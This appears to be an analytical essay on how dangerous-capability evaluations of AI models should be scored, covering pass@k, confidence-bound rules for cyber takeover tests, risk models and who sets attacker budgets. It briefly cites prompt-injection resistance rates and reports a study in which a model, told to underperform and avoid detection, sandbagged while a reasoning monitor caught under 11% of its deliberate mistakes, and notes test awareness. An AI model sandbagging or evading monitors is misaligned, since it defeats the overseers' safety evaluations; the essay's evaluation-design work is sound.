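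On SRE-Bench, pass@k reveals a difference between Sol and Astra that single-attempt scores could not. According to OpenAI, Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so it must have had almost no chance on many of them. Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts, including nearly all the tasks that Sol had failed four times.

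Pass^k is the right measure for safeguards. In one of its tests, OpenAI counts a model as safe against an attacker with n attempts only if it withstands all n. Small changes in an average also matter a great deal for safeguards. In another test, in which hidden instructions in documents or web pages try to take over an agent, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The gain was only 3.6 points, but successful attacks became 18 times rarer. If attacks were independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred attacks succeeds would fall from 98% to 19%.

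For a threshold like Critical, the best starting point is the number of top-tier successes, reported with the number of attempts and their cost. Evaluators can use these figures to calculate the chance of success within any budget. Mean scores and partial progress are useful as early warnings, but they are poor grounds for declaring a model safe.

### A sample rule

A rule based on this measure could work as follows:

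1. Choose the top severity tier, the attacker's budget and the highest acceptable chance of success, L.
2. Divide the budget by the cost of an attempt to get k, the number of attempts the attacker can make.
3. Test the model and calculate U, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate of top-tier successes per attempt.
4. Require stronger safeguards if 1 − (1 − U)^k is greater than L.

The rule is a numerical version of OpenAI's reasoning in August. It requires action when the evidence can't rule out a dangerous ability, even if nobody has yet demonstrated it.

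Anthropic's test on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software can be used to try out this measure. The test's top tier is a complete takeover of a program, which Claude Opus 4.6 never achieved and Claude Mythos Preview achieved ten times. Suppose that L is 50%, an attempt costs $20 and the attacker has $2,000, which is enough for 100 attempts, so k is 100.

Opus 4.6 achieved no takeovers in 7,000 attempts, so U is 0.04% and the bound on the attacker's chance of success is only 4%. If an evaluator had run only 100 of those attempts, U would have been 3% and the bound 95%, and the rule would have required action. That would have been a false alarm, caused entirely by the small size of the test. Irregular's seven Elite challenges, which neither Sol nor Astra solved, would have the same effect.

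For Mythos Preview, the ten takeovers give a U of 0.24%. The bound on the attacker's chance is 22%, below the 50% limit, so the rule would not require action. This is clearly the wrong result, because the model had just taken over ten fully patched programs. The rule is based only on what the next $2,000 might buy and leaves out exploits the model has already produced.

A different budget would change both results.

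| Attacker's budget | Attempts | Bound for Opus 4.6 | Bound for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 100 | 4% | 22% |
| $20,000 | 1,000 | 35% | 91% |
| $200,000 | 10,000 | 99% | nearly 100% |

The rule separates the two models as we would want with a budget of $20,000, but with $200,000 it requires action on both, even though Opus 4.6 had no takeovers in 7,000 attempts.

Adding a second trigger would easily fix the miss. Any confirmed top-tier success against a real, hardened system should require stronger safeguards, whatever the estimated success rate. OpenAI's treatment of Astra came close to this. Evaluators would need to reproduce each success first, since a single false one would otherwise trigger the rule.

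False alarms are harder to avoid. If a model fails every one of n attempts, the bound falls below L only when

n > k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − L).

This means testing with 4.3 times as many attempts as the attacker can make if L is 50%, 28 times as many if L is 10%, and 298 times as many if L is 1%. Evaluators who make only as many attempts as the attacker can, and see no successes, can't rule out a 95% chance that the attacker will succeed.

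More attempts also don't help if the test limits what the model can do. No model completed the cyber range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so hundreds of attempts at 10 million tokens each would have given a reassuringly low upper bound on the success rate, even for Mythos Preview.

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a confidence bound calculated from deliberate failures would be meaningless. When OpenAI told GPT-6.2 Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, though the same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would sandbag without being told to. But Mowshowitz reports that Astra shows more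 signs of knowing when it is being tested.

Under its Preparedness Framework, if a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI will either find a way to bring out the model's full ability or use a conservative upper bound on what it could have scored.

### From a test result to an estimate of harm

A model that often succeeds in a test may add little harm, because skilled attackers might already be able to build or buy the same exploits. To account for this, OpenAI tracks a risk only if a given attacker could not cause the harm on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools available in 2021. For each catastrophic cyber scenario, OpenAI also asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort required, both for well-funded groups and for smaller ones.

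A risk model connects the test result to these questions. In its simplest form,

expected severe attacks per year = number of groups trying × chance that each succeeds within its budget × share of successes that cause serious damage.

Suppose that 50 groups each spend $20,000 a year on attempts that cost $20 each, and that one success in five causes serious damage. If the average success rate is 0.001% per attempt, each group has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in its 1,000 attempts, and we should expect one serious attack per decade. If a new model raises the rate to 0.01%, an increase of less than a hundredth of a percentage point, each group's chance rises to 9.5%, and we should expect almost one serious attack per year.

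We would find the additional harm by subtracting the attacks these groups could have carried out without the model. If they could already buy equally good exploits for less than $20,000, the model might add very little harm.

The inputs to such a model are mostly guesses. An estimate of total damage would also need the cost of each attack, making five uncertain inputs, including p and the groups' budgets. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of about 12. A threshold set in dollars of expected damage would therefore be very hard to apply.

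Comparisons between models are more reliable, because inputs that are the same for both models cancel out. In the example, the new model makes serious attacks about 9.5 times as frequent, regardless of the number of groups or the share of successes that cause damage. This ratio still depends on how many attempts each group can make. It would also be too low if a more capable model attracted new groups, which seems likely.

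Risk models can also help set L, the acceptable chance of success, for each severity tier. Let F be the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a missed danger. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above F / (F + M). This threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal and 1% if M is 99 times F.

Tests for the most severe outcomes therefore need to be the most sensitive, which makes them more expensive. If an attacker has $20,000 to spend and testing finds no successes, clearing a model would cost about $86,000 at an L of 50%, $570,000 at 10% and $6 million at 1%. Splitting a testing budget evenly across tiers would spend too much on crashes and too little on takeovers.

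### Disputed alarms

Developers will dispute alarms from a rule like this, sometimes with good reason. When a test produces one success or none, a company can fairly argue that the alarm reflects luck or a small sample. If every alarm meant canceling a release, few would accept a rule that produced many false alarms.

OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that a company can tolerate some false alarms if its first response is temporary and more testing follows quickly. After the first alarm, OpenAI introduced reversible measures, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and monitoring of everything the model did with tools. The final rating came 25 days later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development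 and release. These burdens are substantial, but much smaller than that of abandoning a model.

Thresholds based on average scores also lead to disputes. Astra was below the threshold for hands-on biological knowledge if refusals counted as failures and above it if they counted as successes. A confirmed exploit is harder to dispute, because independent experts can test it on the same software.

### Who chooses the budget

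The attacker's budget is the easiest part of the rule to manipulate. Raising it from $2,000 to $20,000 in the entry-point test changed the decision about Mythos Preview. A developer that wanted to release a model could choose a small budget and describe the result as a pass.

Developers already have similar freedom with average scores. OpenAI now has four tests for Critical ability in biology, three of them new, and Astra was below the threshold on all four. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and says most were difficult to set. For the three new tests, it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more. Revising new tests is sensible, but it also lets the company change the thresholds used to judge its own models.

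The obvious remedy is for someone other than the developer to set or approve the budget, the top tier and the acceptable chance of success before testing begins. Each budget should reflect what a particular kind of attacker could spend on a target, perhaps $20,000 for a criminal group and $2 million for a government. The developer would then publish the number of attempts, the number of top-tier successes and the total cost, so that readers who disagree with the chosen budget could recalculate the result with their own. OpenAI could add these numbers when it revises the Preparedness Framework, as it said in August it would.

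No evaluator could afford to show through failed attempts alone that a model is safe in the hands of the best-funded attackers. For an attacker budget of $2 million and an L of 10%, that would take about $57 million of testing without a single success. A developer can either spend far less and assume that such attackers will succeed, or look for other evidence that they won't. The best evidence would come from the step where attacks currently fail, such as escaping a browser's sandbox. If a model reaches that step hundreds of times and never completes it, the developer has some reason for confidence. Once the model completes it even occasionally, the developer should assume that an attacker with $2 million can complete the whole attack.
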